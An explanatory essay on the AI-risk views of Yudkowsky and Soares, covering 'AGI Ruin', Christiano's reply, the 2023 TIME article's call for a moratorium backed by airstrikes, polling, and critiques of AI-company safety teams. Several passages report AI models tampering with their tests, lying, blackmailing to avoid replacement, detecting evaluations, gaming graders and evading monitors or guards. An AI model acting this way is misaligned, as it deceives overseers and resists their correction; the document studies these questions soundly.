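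The post's April Fool's Day date left some readers unsure what Yudkowsky meant. Near the end, he had an imaginary reader ask whether it was an April Fool's joke. He answered "Why, of course!" and then, when pressed, told the reader to work out what was true. A colleague at MIRI posted a clarification, which Yudkowsky and Soares had both read and endorsed, explaining that only the title and the answer about April Fool's Day were jokes. Yudkowsky did think survival very unlikely, but MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and did not require its researchers to share his view. In a survey the year before, five MIRI researchers had put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Five replies are a small sample, but three of the five researchers thought humanity had at least a 30% chance of avoiding disaster.

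The clarification also comes closest to the founders' own explanation for speaking out. The colleague guessed that they had gradually grown gloomier, were less sure what anyone should do, and now thought survival was more likely if people in the field talked more frankly. Outsiders have offered other explanations.

The post drew more than 500 comments. One reader swore at the idea and said that helping humanity die with dignity felt like giving up. Another had cried over the post and asked MIRI for guidance on coping with it. Some found it a relief, and one of them compared it to "falling out of an illusion" and finding their feet on the ground.

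The most constructive objection came from Jeffrey Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. In card games such as Magic: The Gathering, an "out" is a card that could win you a game you are losing. A player who is far behind should plan around drawing one, however unlikely, instead of trying to lose by less. Ladish accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was probably doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival. He thought his strategy was identical to Yudkowsky's, but objected to the phrase "dying with dignity" because it makes people think of terminally ill patients who have stopped fighting. He had just spoken to a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail. This is one second-hand case, and Ladish said he was unsure how large the effect was.

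Some who replied to Ladish thought his version was riskier, because a Magic player knows which cards are left in the deck, but nobody knows all the ways an AI catastrophe might be prevented. Someone who believes they have found the only way might do something reckless and spoil other ways they had never noticed. Ladish thought the bigger problem was that too few people were trying to come up with good plans. A later post, *Success without dignity*, disputes the premise itself. Its author had not heard a knockdown argument for doom and could imagine humanity surviving with very little dignity, though he granted that many people would find this wishful.

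### The 43 points of "AGI Ruin"

In June 2022, Yudkowsky set out his reasons in *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 points that he described as "individual rants" (Yudkowsky, 2022). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle roughly the full range of mental tasks people can.) He would settle for a powerful AI that could do something to end the danger with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He thought alignment was possible, and wrote that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without that textbook, he expected them to fail on their first attempt and have no chance to try again.

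| Points | Subject | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | Why nobody can avoid the problem | AI will far exceed human ability, many groups will be able to build it, and weak AI cannot stop them |
| 10–15 | Moving from safe to dangerous systems | Training that works on weak systems will fail on powerful ones |
| 16–24 | Giving a system the right goals | Rewarding good behaviour does not reliably produce good goals |
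| 25–33 | Checking a system | People cannot read its reasoning or foresee what its plans will do |
| 34–36 | Containing it | Rival AIs may cooperate against people, and a locked-up AI may manipulate its guards |
| 37–43 | The field | Researchers are not making real progress and have no plan |

Christiano (2022) replied soon afterwards in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which listed 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He agreed that AI had a good chance of permanently taking control from humanity, and that maximising log odds was a sensible aim when things looked bad. He gave little argument for most of his disagreements, so the list shows where he and Yudkowsky differed more than it shows who was right.

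### No second try

Yudkowsky's argument that humanity gets only one attempt begins with competition. Graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better methods. He expected that two years after one group became able to destroy the world with AI, five others would be able to as well. A careful company could not solve this by holding back. Somebody would have to use AI to stop everyone else, which he called a "pivotal act". His example was destroying all the world's graphics processors. He did not recommend this, and used it only to indicate how much power the task would take.

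A system that could do that could also kill everyone. Its makers would have to get its alignment right the first time they ran it at full strength, because nobody would be left to learn from a mistake. They could experiment on weaker systems beforehand, but Yudkowsky thought many of the worst problems would not show up there. He acknowledged that stopping all hardware and software progress worldwide would remove the deadline, but he did not propose doing so.

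Christiano agreed that the first critical try had to succeed, but he thought researchers could learn useful things before it. They already had small-scale alignment failures to study and unmet standards for understanding networks to work toward. He worried that companies could build valuable products without doing this work, so nothing would force them to finish it in time. He thought this made the problem much harder for institutions but not much harder as science.

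He also called the pivotal act "misguided". He argued that aligned AI could reduce the danger gradually, by speeding up safety research and convincingly demonstrating what unaligned AI might do. He also argued that a company able to destroy everybody else's processors could dictate terms to the whole world, so governments would rightly treat it as a threat to their existence.

Much of this depends on how quickly AI's abilities grow. If AI goes from harmless to overwhelming in one jump, the leading group has to solve everything at once. If its abilities grow over several years, people can see and correct smaller failures, and AI can help with the research before it is able to take over. Christiano expected more gradual growth, though he thought the change might still take only years, or possibly months.

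### Training that stops working

People can safely train an AI by trial and error only while it is too weak to kill them. After that, they have to rely on it to keep behaving well when it is much more capable and faces situations it never met in training. Yudkowsky expected its abilities to carry over to those situations better than its good behaviour. Training corrects a system's false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but nothing similar corrects a goal that matches its makers' wishes in every training example and differs from them elsewhere.

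Yudkowsky's main evidence was human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, and for most of history human desires served that end fairly well. Then people became clever enough to invent contraception, and could satisfy their desires without spreading their genes. Yudkowsky called this the one case in which an optimisation process had produced general intelligence, and he expected gradient descent to lead to a similar mismatch.

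He thought the usual remedies would fail too. The feedback technique OpenAI applied to its language models relies on people's judgements, and people make systematic mistakes. A capable system could learn to produce whatever scores well, including outputs that fool the person scoring. A system that understood its situation might also behave well during training to avoid correction. Training a system until a detector for dangerous thoughts stopped finding any would partly reward thoughts the detector could not pick up.

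Christiano considered evolution a weak comparison because developers can shape training on purpose, and he preferred the comparison to animal breeding. He thought that breeding humans for friendliness would probably produce friendly humans across the present range of human abilities. If the friendliest and smartest of them then ran the breeding programme carefully, it might break down only far beyond that range. Developers also keep training AI as it improves, so they need not rely on a single leap from weak to strong systems. And they could study deception in weaker systems before it became deadly.

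Neither comparison proves much, since selecting for genes and breeding animals both differ from adjusting the numbers in a network, but each shows how a good or bad outcome could come about. They give more support to Christiano's conclusion that the difficulty was uncertain than to Yudkowsky's near-certainty. The risk would still be very high by the standards of any other technology, and Christiano did not suggest otherwise.

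### A field without a plan

The last seven points were about people. Yudkowsky repeated his complaint about researchers who chose safe, publishable projects. He added that the field couldn't recognise real progress, so another billion dollars would produce "mostly noise". He argued that young optimists in most sciences try something, fail and become wiser, but that the first serious failure in this field would kill everyone. He also thought that a civilisation likely to survive would have a written plan by now, and that every plan he had seen had obvious holes.

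Yudkowsky then wrote that he had worked all this out without anyone prompting him, and that reading the list could not make someone a first-rate researcher. A real peer, he said, could have written it unaided. He had tried for years to find people who could replace him, yet he was still the one writing it, "one tired guy with health problems". This passage comes closer than anything else in the list to what Weber meant by authority based on personal insight, because it makes Yudkowsky's special ability a reason to listen. But Yudkowsky regretted being so hard to replace and said that some of his analysis was certainly wrong. Most of the other points also give reasons that readers can weigh without trusting him.

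Christiano agreed that many safety projects avoided the key difficulties and that no existing plan was likely to work without a lot of revision. He did not accept that Yudkowsky was the only person who could see the problems. A report from Christiano's Alignment Research Center described at least ten difficulties of the same kind, about half of which Yudkowsky had left out. He also did not think MIRI's failures showed much, since society had spent very little effort on alignment and MIRI would probably fail at most problems that established sciences routinely solve. He brought up two of Yudkowsky's old predictions, that physicists were wrong about the Higgs boson and that real AI would probably come from a small group instead of a large industry, and offered to compete with him at forecasting. Overall, he thought Yudkowsky raised many good considerations but made claims "much stronger than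 anything suggested by actual argument".

*Linkpost Christiano on agreement disagreement with Yudkowsky* said that Christiano's list expressed its writer's own views better but lacked the "rhetorical oomph" of Yudkowsky's list, "AGI Ruin". One reader was less worried after reading "AGI Ruin", having expected Yudkowsky to raise some new obstacle and found none. Another commenter complained that most people would take it as telling them to keep quiet even if they thought they had a solution, because they were not Yudkowsky.

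One commenter on Christiano's reply said that they had privately written their own list of disagreements with "AGI Ruin", and that it overlapped heavily with Christiano's. Yudkowsky asked, "Why privately?!" and wondered whether people were afraid to disagree with him until Christiano did so first. He said he had seen the same thing on his own side, where the tone of the whole discussion had changed quickly once he "was first to say everybody's dead".

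## What did the 2023 TIME article ask for, and what did it change?

Until 2023 Yudkowsky had mostly shared his pessimism about AI with other specialists. On 29 March that year he presented it to a general audience in a TIME article titled "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". He was responding to an open letter that asked for much less.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest language model, released that March, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Developers and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. The letter also called for lasting measures, including new regulators, tracking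 of large pools of computing power and legal liability for harm caused by AI.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Stuart Russell, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several non-profits. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the chief executives of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. A few of the early signatures were false because the letter leaked before the institute was ready to publish it widely. The number of signatories later passed 31,000.

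The institute acknowledged that its longer list of reforms would take more than six months, but hoped a pause would build the political will for them. It also told people who feared losing ground to other countries that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. Yudkowsky thought six months was far too short to make AI safe. He respected the people who signed and thought a brief moratorium was better than none, but he did not sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

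### The case Yudkowsky made to the public

Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that if anyone built a superhumanly capable AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". As in "AGI Ruin", he thought people could in principle survive building it, but not with what they knew then. OpenAI planned to have a future AI work out how to align AI, and he wrote that DeepMind had no plan at all. Researchers had taken more than 60 years to get AI to its abilities at the time, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. This comparison is only a rough guide, since how long a technology took to build is weak evidence of how long it will take to make safe.

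Yudkowsky turned to governments because he thought the industry could not stop itself. Many researchers, he wrote, believed they were heading for catastrophe but kept working because others would carry on if they quit. An AI developer replied on a forum that this was false, and that he and his colleagues did the work because they expected it to benefit humanity. Another commenter, who often talked to staff at OpenAI and DeepMind, had heard them put the chance of doom at 0.1% to 10%, and could not remember meeting anyone in such a job who put it above 50%. If those conversations were typical, Yudkowsky was right that some developers saw a serious risk, but few shared his view that disaster was the likely outcome.

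In 2021 Yudkowsky had doubted that public fear would help much. By the 2023 article he had "a tiny flash of hope", because friends had told him that people outside the industry, when they first heard of the danger, said that perhaps nobody should build such a thing. He also quoted an email from his partner about her grief when her daughter lost a tooth and she thought that the girl might not grow up. He called this "the insider conversation". One forum reader objected that it was a conversation between one couple at the pessimistic extreme of the field.

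The article gave little of the reasoning behind its main claim. Yudkowsky described how an AI might escape from computers by emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order. But he left out orthogonality and instrumental convergence, his usual explanations of why it would harm anyone. A commenter who noticed this omission found it hard to blame readers for being unconvinced. Newcomers who did believe him had to rely largely on his standing, or on his word that many researchers agreed.

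### What he wanted governments to do

Yudkowsky's central demand was an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, the computations that produce the most capable models, with no exemption for governments or militaries. If the United States went first, it would have to convince China that it was not seeking an advantage. He could imagine exempting AI built only for biology, provided that developers did not train it on text from the internet or let it start to talk or plan. He would drop that exemption at once if it complicated an agreement.

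Governments would also shut down all large clusters of graphics processors. They would limit how much computing power anyone could use to train an AI, and keep lowering the limit, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, the limit would have to halve every year too, just to keep AI from improving, and after five years it would be about 3% of the original. A limit that at first affected a handful of companies could therefore end up applying to much smaller computers.

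The article called for countries to make immediate international agreements and track every graphics processor sold, so that the work could not move abroad. Tracking is practical only because large training runs need so many of these chips in one place. The article did not specify who would do the tracking, the size above which a cluster would be illegal, or the conditions for ending the moratorium. Yudkowsky and Soares argued for a halt again in their 2025 book, and MIRI has since drafted an international agreement.

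### Airstrikes and nuclear war

In the most notorious passage, Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, other countries should fear war with it less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing human extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange. He also wanted allied nuclear powers to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs.

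Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Yudkowsky wanted to "threaten to nuke countries" that continued the research. He had not written this. On 31 March he explained that he meant a conventional strike on a data centre, even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. Vice's headline was fairer than its report, because he had ranked nuclear war as less bad than extinction by AI.

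Vice also argued that an American airstrike on a Chinese data centre, or the reverse, would start a war. Yudkowsky replied with an argument about deterrence: if Britain, America and China believed that a Russian cluster might kill everyone, they would bomb it whatever Russia threatened, so they should say so in advance so that Russia would know not to build it. He thought unclear threats had helped start both world wars. The argument works only if Russia believes the threat. If it builds the cluster anyway, the allies have to choose between backing down and attacking a nuclear power.

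Another objection was legal. A commenter on a forum copy of TIME's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* said they knew of no treaty that let its members attack a non-member that had not attacked first. Yudkowsky agreed that most agreements bind only their signatories and that his proposal was extraordinary, but he cited Israel's 1981 destruction of Iraq's unfinished Osirak nuclear reactor as a precedent. The commenter replied that this strike had itself broken international law. The Osirak strike shows that a state can destroy a dangerous facility in another country without a nuclear war, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

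Many people said the article called for violence. In his clarification of 30 March, Yudkowsky replied that all laws and treaties ultimately rest on force, and that writers should be honest about this so that readers can judge whether a law justifies that force. He distinguished lawful force by governments from violence by individuals. For example, he opposed laws that restrict house-building but did not endorse shooting a city councillor who enforced them. Some forum users were unpersuaded, arguing that bombing a country that has signed no treaty is much closer to preventive war than to ordinary law enforcement.

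Some of the misreading came from how people interpret political statements. *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms* distinguishes conversations in which people judge a claim in isolation from those in which they also hold the speaker responsible for what it might imply. Policy debates are the second kind, so saying that one outcome is worse than another can sound like support for the less bad one. Yudkowsky was used to readers who judge claims in isolation. But readers who objected to his position on airstrikes had not misread him, because he had recommended that governments be ready to carry them out.

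He did not expect any government to adopt the plan. He wrote in the second clarification that he had spent twenty years trying to create better options and that he expected everyone to die.

### A question at the White House

On 30 March, the day after the article appeared, Peter Doocy of Fox News raised it at the White House press briefing. He had first asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the government would regulate AI as the open letter wanted. According to the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), she pointed to principles the administration had published the previous October and said that "a comprehensive process" was under way.

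Doocy then told her that an expert from MIRI expected everyone on Earth to die without an indefinite pause, and asked whether she agreed that this "does not sound good". She and the reporters laughed. "It sounds crazy," he said. "But is it?" She repeated that there was a comprehensive process. He asked whether President Biden worried that AI might become self-aware, though Yudkowsky had written that the danger did not depend on machine consciousness. She said the administration took the issue very seriously, thanked Doocy "for the drama" and moved on. The next reporter introduced a question about an American journalist detained in Russia as "a little more serious topic".

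The Independent covered the laughter itself in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (Asher, 2023). The TIME article had reached the White House within a day, but Jean-Pierre announced no new policy in reply and did not discuss the moratorium.

### Objections from people who shared the worry

Some of the sharpest criticism came from forums whose members already took AI risk seriously. One commenter thought the plan made sense for someone 99% sure of doom but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put the chance below 20%, because bombing Chinese data centres could kill everybody sooner. Another replied that a 15% chance of extinction ought to frighten governments far more than nuclear war does. The decision depends on how much the threat of force would lower the danger from AI and how much it would raise the danger of nuclear war, but neither commenter addressed this. Someone in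 the same discussion asked for those two numbers and got no estimate of either.

One critic objected on philosophical grounds that Yudkowsky's near-certainty made him an outlier even among experts, and that outliers should be very careful about acting on their own views. The same critic added that Yudkowsky was only advising governments, which would also hear from other experts, and that this was much less worrying than acting alone. Another critic predicted that such warnings would lead to terrorist attacks on AI researchers. Others answered that people have to be able to discuss a danger even if somebody might react with violence.

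Many complaints were about tone. A forum user reported that people at one leading AI laboratory mostly thought Yudkowsky came across as "an unhinged lunatic". Another thought he should have worked out a detailed proposal with policy experts before making an emotional appeal to millions of readers. A third told MIRI that the tone did not seem professional enough. His defenders replied that years of cautious diplomacy had failed and that he might as well tell people what he believed. One defender sent the article to four friends outside the field. At least one found it overwrought, but still thought it sensible to put safeguards on a powerful technology that nobody understood well.

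### How readers reacted

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of threats to human survival, tested the article on American readers in April 2023. For its paper *AI X-risk in the News*, it recruited 350 adults through Prolific, a website that finds people for surveys. Seven groups of 50 each read or watched a different news item about AI and answered the same questions before and after. One question was to name three events that might cause human extinction in the next hundred years. The Observatory counted a person as more aware if AI featured more prominently in their second answer than in their first.

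The table compares Yudkowsky's article with four of the other items. The voting figures come from a companion post, the Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium*.

| Item | People with greater awareness | Rise in estimated chance of extinction (points) | Rise in concern (0–10 scale) | Rise in likelihood of voting (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's article in TIME | 48% | 11 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
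| CNN interview with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| CNBC item with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist | 48% | 9 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Fox News article on an AI pioneer's warning | about 30% | about 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Fox News video on the White House's response | about 30% | about 8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Yudkowsky's article produced the largest rise in the estimated chance of extinction, so there is no sign that its tone put these readers off. But Russell's and Marcus's calls for only a pause did about as well. An item from The Economist scored 52% for awareness, but with 50 people in each group, that is only two people more than a score of 48%. The Fox News video has the same title as the channel's report on Doocy's exchange with Jean-Pierre. If it showed that exchange, people who saw officials laugh at the warning became less worried than people who read it in Yudkowsky's own words, though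 fewer of the Fox group trusted the outlet.

A serious weakness of the design is that all seven groups saw something about AI, so nobody knows how much the answers would have changed simply because people were asked twice and could guess what the survey was about. The Observatory measured only immediate effects. Its earlier study of 500 people, described in *Paper Summary*, cites other research suggesting that about half of such effects last. A commenter also pointed out that people on Prolific are unusually liberal and educated. The Observatory replied, correctly, that a small sample is enough to detect a large change, but a larger sample of the same kind of people would have the same bias.

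The survey covered a six-month pause, not Yudkowsky's main demand. Across all seven items, the share of respondents who wanted laboratories to pause rose from 24% to 39%. The voting question measured how likely people were to vote in a referendum on a temporary pause, so a higher score could mean greater interest without greater support. Even so, a member of the Observatory later told MIRI that the article's numbers were "actually pretty good".

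### Public opinion in 2026

Companies have since trained systems far more capable than GPT-4, and no worldwide moratorium exists. But many Americans now want AI to slow down. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an Associated Press-NORC poll, published in October 2026, in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. By then, even leaders of the companies building the most advanced systems were calling for a slowdown, while President Trump opposed one because he feared China would get ahead.

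Support for a halt depends on what pollsters ask. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The same month, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reported majority support for a bill that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. People who want AI to slow down may well support a bill described as a pause without wanting the indefinite shutdown Yudkowsky proposed.

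The Future of Life Institute has moved closer to Yudkowsky's position. Its Statement on Superintelligence, dated September 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The statement does not mention airstrikes or any other means of enforcement. It has more than 134,000 signatures, over four times as many as the pause letter.

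Polls like these cannot show how much of the change is due to the TIME article, and the Existential Risk Observatory's figures suggest that other causes mattered. The share of people who named AI as a possible cause of extinction before seeing any of the Observatory's news items rose from about 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, which the Observatory attributed to coverage of ChatGPT. The figure has since reached 34%, and the Observatory suggests faster progress in AI and heavy media attention as reasons for the latest rise (*34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*). Not everyone who wants AI to slow down is afraid of extinction. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his biggest worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

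## What do the founders hold against safety teams inside AI companies?

Yudkowsky and Soares, along with colleagues and allies, have made four complaints about safety teams inside AI companies. They say that the teams' research plans avoid the hardest part of alignment, that safety staff make a dangerous business look respectable, that companies attract and reward optimists, and that careful institutional language hides the danger. A team could deserve one of these complaints and not the others. Its research might be excellent, for example, while its presence helped the company recruit people for more dangerous work.

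### Plans that miss the hard part

*On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, which Soares published in July 2022, a month after "AGI Ruin", gives the fullest version of the technical complaint. Soares went through about a dozen research proposals and argued that most of them did not address the central problem, which he called the "sharp left turn". This is a fairly sudden version of the mismatch Yudkowsky had described, in which an AI's abilities carry over to new situations without its good behaviour carrying over too.

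One proposal was to train AI to be truthful, so that people could ask it whether it was planning to deceive them. Soares replied that nobody knew how to keep a powerful AI pursuing any chosen goal after the sharp left turn, even one as simple as making as many diamonds as possible. Truthfulness is much harder to define than a diamond, which is just carbon atoms in a certain arrangement, because whether a statement is truthful depends on what the listener understands and on what counts as misleading.

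Christiano's Alignment Research Center hoped to train one AI system to reveal what another knew and to warn people when the other began to consider deception. Soares expected the monitoring system to fail just when the other AI started thinking in new concepts of its own. He thought a monitor that could keep up would have to be very powerful, so people would need to align it too. Christiano answered that Soares seemed to be saying only that the method might not work, and that the discussion was too vague to explain why.

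Soares was criticizing the whole field, including many people who worked outside the AI companies. He thought most newcomers either missed the problem or studied some quirk of current systems that had little to do with it. At worst, in his view, they did work that made AI more capable "with a thin veneer of alignment research". He made an exception for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, although he thought its usual goals were too modest.

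Soares also called everyone he criticised virtuous, and he did not blame people who tried and failed more than those who never tried. He did not consider alignment extraordinarily hard, either. In *A central AI alignment problem*, posted shortly before, he had explained that he was pessimistic largely because almost nobody was working on the technical challenges that seemed most central to him, and his prophecy was "death by problem not assailed".

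### Asking AI to do the research

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, one of the company's founders. According to the AXRP interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team planned to build a trustworthy AI that was about as good as a person at alignment research, then have it solve the rest of the alignment problem. The team gave itself four years to do this.

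In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) says he thinks aligning a human-level AI researcher is easier than aligning a superintelligence directly. Alignment researchers can check the work of a human-level AI in their own field because they can read and understand it. If people can work out how to align a superintelligence, an AI with the same research ability should be able to as well.

Critics replied that the same assistant would also help the rest of the company build more powerful AI. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* argues that an aligned AI is probably much harder to build than an unaligned one, so it would be surprising if the assistant sped up safety research more than everything else. Alignment research could then speed up greatly and still fall further behind.

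Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, supports the plan to automate alignment research but does not think it spares people the hard work. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) points out that somebody must first align the automated researcher, which may itself require solving some of the hard problems. People who have never worked on those problems will also struggle to judge its results. And if companies are racing each other, the automated researcher may not have time to finish.

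A commenter on Leike's post also objected that human science catches many errors because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one AI may all make the same mistake. If ten reviewers each have a one-in-five chance of missing a flaw, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million when their mistakes are independent, but still one in five when they are copies that always miss the same flaws. Leike suggests having AI systems replicate important results many times, but this would not remove errors that all the copies share.

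### What current models can show

Leike had been publicly optimistic about alignment since 2022, though he admits that how the technology would develop was much less clear then. In early 2025 he became less optimistic. Companies were relying more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting results, and the new models were misbehaving. One Anthropic model tampered with the tests for its code, one OpenAI model lied a lot, and most of the new models would blackmail people to avoid being replaced. Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote a worried memo to his colleagues.

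He now thinks the memo aged badly. Anthropic tests its models by having one AI place another in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and try to make it misbehave, while a third AI judges the result. By this measure, the models Anthropic released in September and November 2025 were far better aligned than those it had released in May. Fairly simple additions to the training data nearly eliminated one kind of misbehaviour, which includes the blackmail. Leike calls the measure very imperfect, partly because models sometimes detect that they are being tested. But when Anthropic removed some training data that had made one model especially likely to identify situations as tests, the model did so less often and also behaved better.

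These results are evidence against anyone who expected current models to resist correction. They are weaker evidence against Soares, who wrote in 2022 that his view did not predict much more warning before the sharp left turn. He complained that other researchers planned to wait to see whether language models had unusual trouble with ethical questions, though he had never said they would. His view is therefore compatible with the good news of 2025, but very little could prove it wrong before it was too late.

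Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, makes a similar distinction. He considers most current models pretty well aligned, but thinks researchers haven't yet run into the reasons to expect serious difficulty. People can still read what models do and spot most of their bad behaviour. He worries most about training AI on tasks that take a long time in the real world, such as running a company. Such tasks reward gathering money and influence, and a system that develops its own long-term goals has a reason to behave well until training is over. At the start of 2024 he gave this a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic, and in late 2025 he thought developers had barely begun the kind of training that would test it. He wants researchers to create the problem deliberately in experimental models, so that they can study it safely and both sides can learn from it in advance.

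The founders and the company researchers agree that nobody has solved the alignment of superintelligence. Leike calls it "an unsolved problem" and says that current work is on "easy mode", because the models are not yet really superhuman. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. OpenAI's main way of checking its models is to read the reasoning they write out before they act, and Pachocki reported that this was becoming less reliable. In March 2026, Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* had also judged that alignment was improving, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

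Bensinger and colleagues disagree with Leike about the odds and about what to do in the meantime. They expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. Leike thinks the problem increasingly looks solvable, and he wants to solve it while companies go on building. An older post, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, accepts much of the founders' diagnosis without their pessimism. It argues that the field was badly off track, but that alignment was an ordinary machine-learning problem that a serious effort could solve.

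### The end of the Superalignment team

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in 2024, less than a year after announcing it. Leike left the company that May, and Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike* says he left over concerns about how much priority OpenAI gave to safety. He went on to lead alignment work at Anthropic.

Matthew Gray, who helped Soares review company safety policies in 2023, had called the team's four-year goal "wildly unrealistic", though he was glad that OpenAI had made a checkable prediction. The four years would have run until July 2027, but the team did not last long enough to test the prediction. Leike is still pursuing a version of the team's plan at Anthropic, where he says AI now writes almost all the research code. Pachocki still puts an automated AI researcher at the top of OpenAI's priorities.

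The episode is better evidence about power within AI companies than about safety research. A company can announce an ambitious safety team and then close it, and researchers who object can do little except leave. But Leike's departure is some evidence against the idea that optimists make compliant employees, because he was one of the best-known optimists in the field.

### Respectability

The moral complaint is that safety staff, besides doing research, may help a company recruit idealistic people and deflect criticism. Rob Bensinger, who has worked at MIRI for 13 years, wrote in 2026 that much of the effective altruism movement's work on AI risk functioned in practice as a talent pipeline for Anthropic. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that Anthropic's safety promises had given senior employees "social license to work at Anthropic". His remark appears in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling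 Policy v3*, an April 2026 blog post collecting reactions to a change in the company's safety framework. In the same post, another critic recalls that Anthropic employees justified working there in 2022 by telling him the company would not push the frontier of AI. Anthropic now builds some of the most capable models in the world.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Bensinger that things would have gone worse if safety-minded people had stayed out of AI companies. He argued that Anthropic would not exist, and the race would be between xAI, Meta and OpenAI, with safety teams that did little more than stop chatbots from saying bad words. He thought the world might have gained a couple of years but would have wasted them, since governments and the public only pay attention as the danger gets close. The Existential Risk Observatory's surveys partly fit this, because awareness of the risk grew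 as AI improved. But extra years would have given researchers more time to work on alignment, with or without public attention.

Bensinger answered that he had heard this argument before. When MIRI privately expressed doubts about OpenAI in its early days, people said it was crucial to support Sam Altman and Elon Musk because they did not trust the head of DeepMind. In his view, being slightly better than a rival does not make a company safe enough to succeed.

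Alexander also thought MIRI should begin by admitting its own part in the race, because Yudkowsky had introduced DeepMind's founders to their first major investor. Bensinger did not think MIRI had sped up AI overall, or at least not by much. Neither could prove his case, because nobody can observe how AI would have developed without MIRI. But we can check part of the moral complaint by looking at whether Anthropic kept the promises that attracted people worried about AI.

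### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out several levels of AI ability and the safeguards each required. A model that could help someone make biological weapons, for instance, would need strong protection against misuse and theft. If Anthropic's models advanced faster than its safeguards, the company would pause training or delay release.

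Soares reviewed this policy in October 2023, when the British government asked leading AI companies to describe their precautions before a summit on AI safety. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), he ranked Anthropic's answer first of the six he looked at and gave them all an F. He was glad that companies were starting to name conditions under which they would pause. But he thought they should stop unless they had a very good reason to continue, whereas they planned to build stronger systems unless something went wrong.

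Anthropic gave up the pause commitment on 24 February 2026, explaining that its thresholds had proved much harder to apply than it expected (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. The political climate had also turned against regulation, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

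*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research organisation GovAI, compares the old and new policies. The table lists the main changes they found.

| Question | Old policy | New policy from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if Anthropic can't make a model safe enough? | It pauses development and release | It makes no promise to pause |
| Must it stop state-backed hackers from stealing future models? | Yes, at higher levels of ability | This becomes a recommendation for the whole industry |
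| Do existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons remain? | Yes | Yes, whatever competitors do |
| What if competitors take fewer precautions? | It starts with strict safeguards and may relax them | It starts with weaker ones and adds more if others do, or if it has a clear lead |
| What does it publish? | Reports on individual models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months, and a list of non-binding safety goals |

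Holden Karnofsky, who helped invent this kind of policy in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, led the revision. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he argues that protecting future models from state-backed hackers in time could require a pause of several years. He does not think Anthropic should pause while its competitors carry on. He expects that, without clear proof of danger, others would see a lone pause as crying wolf. He does not rule out that a lone pause could be the best option in some future situation.

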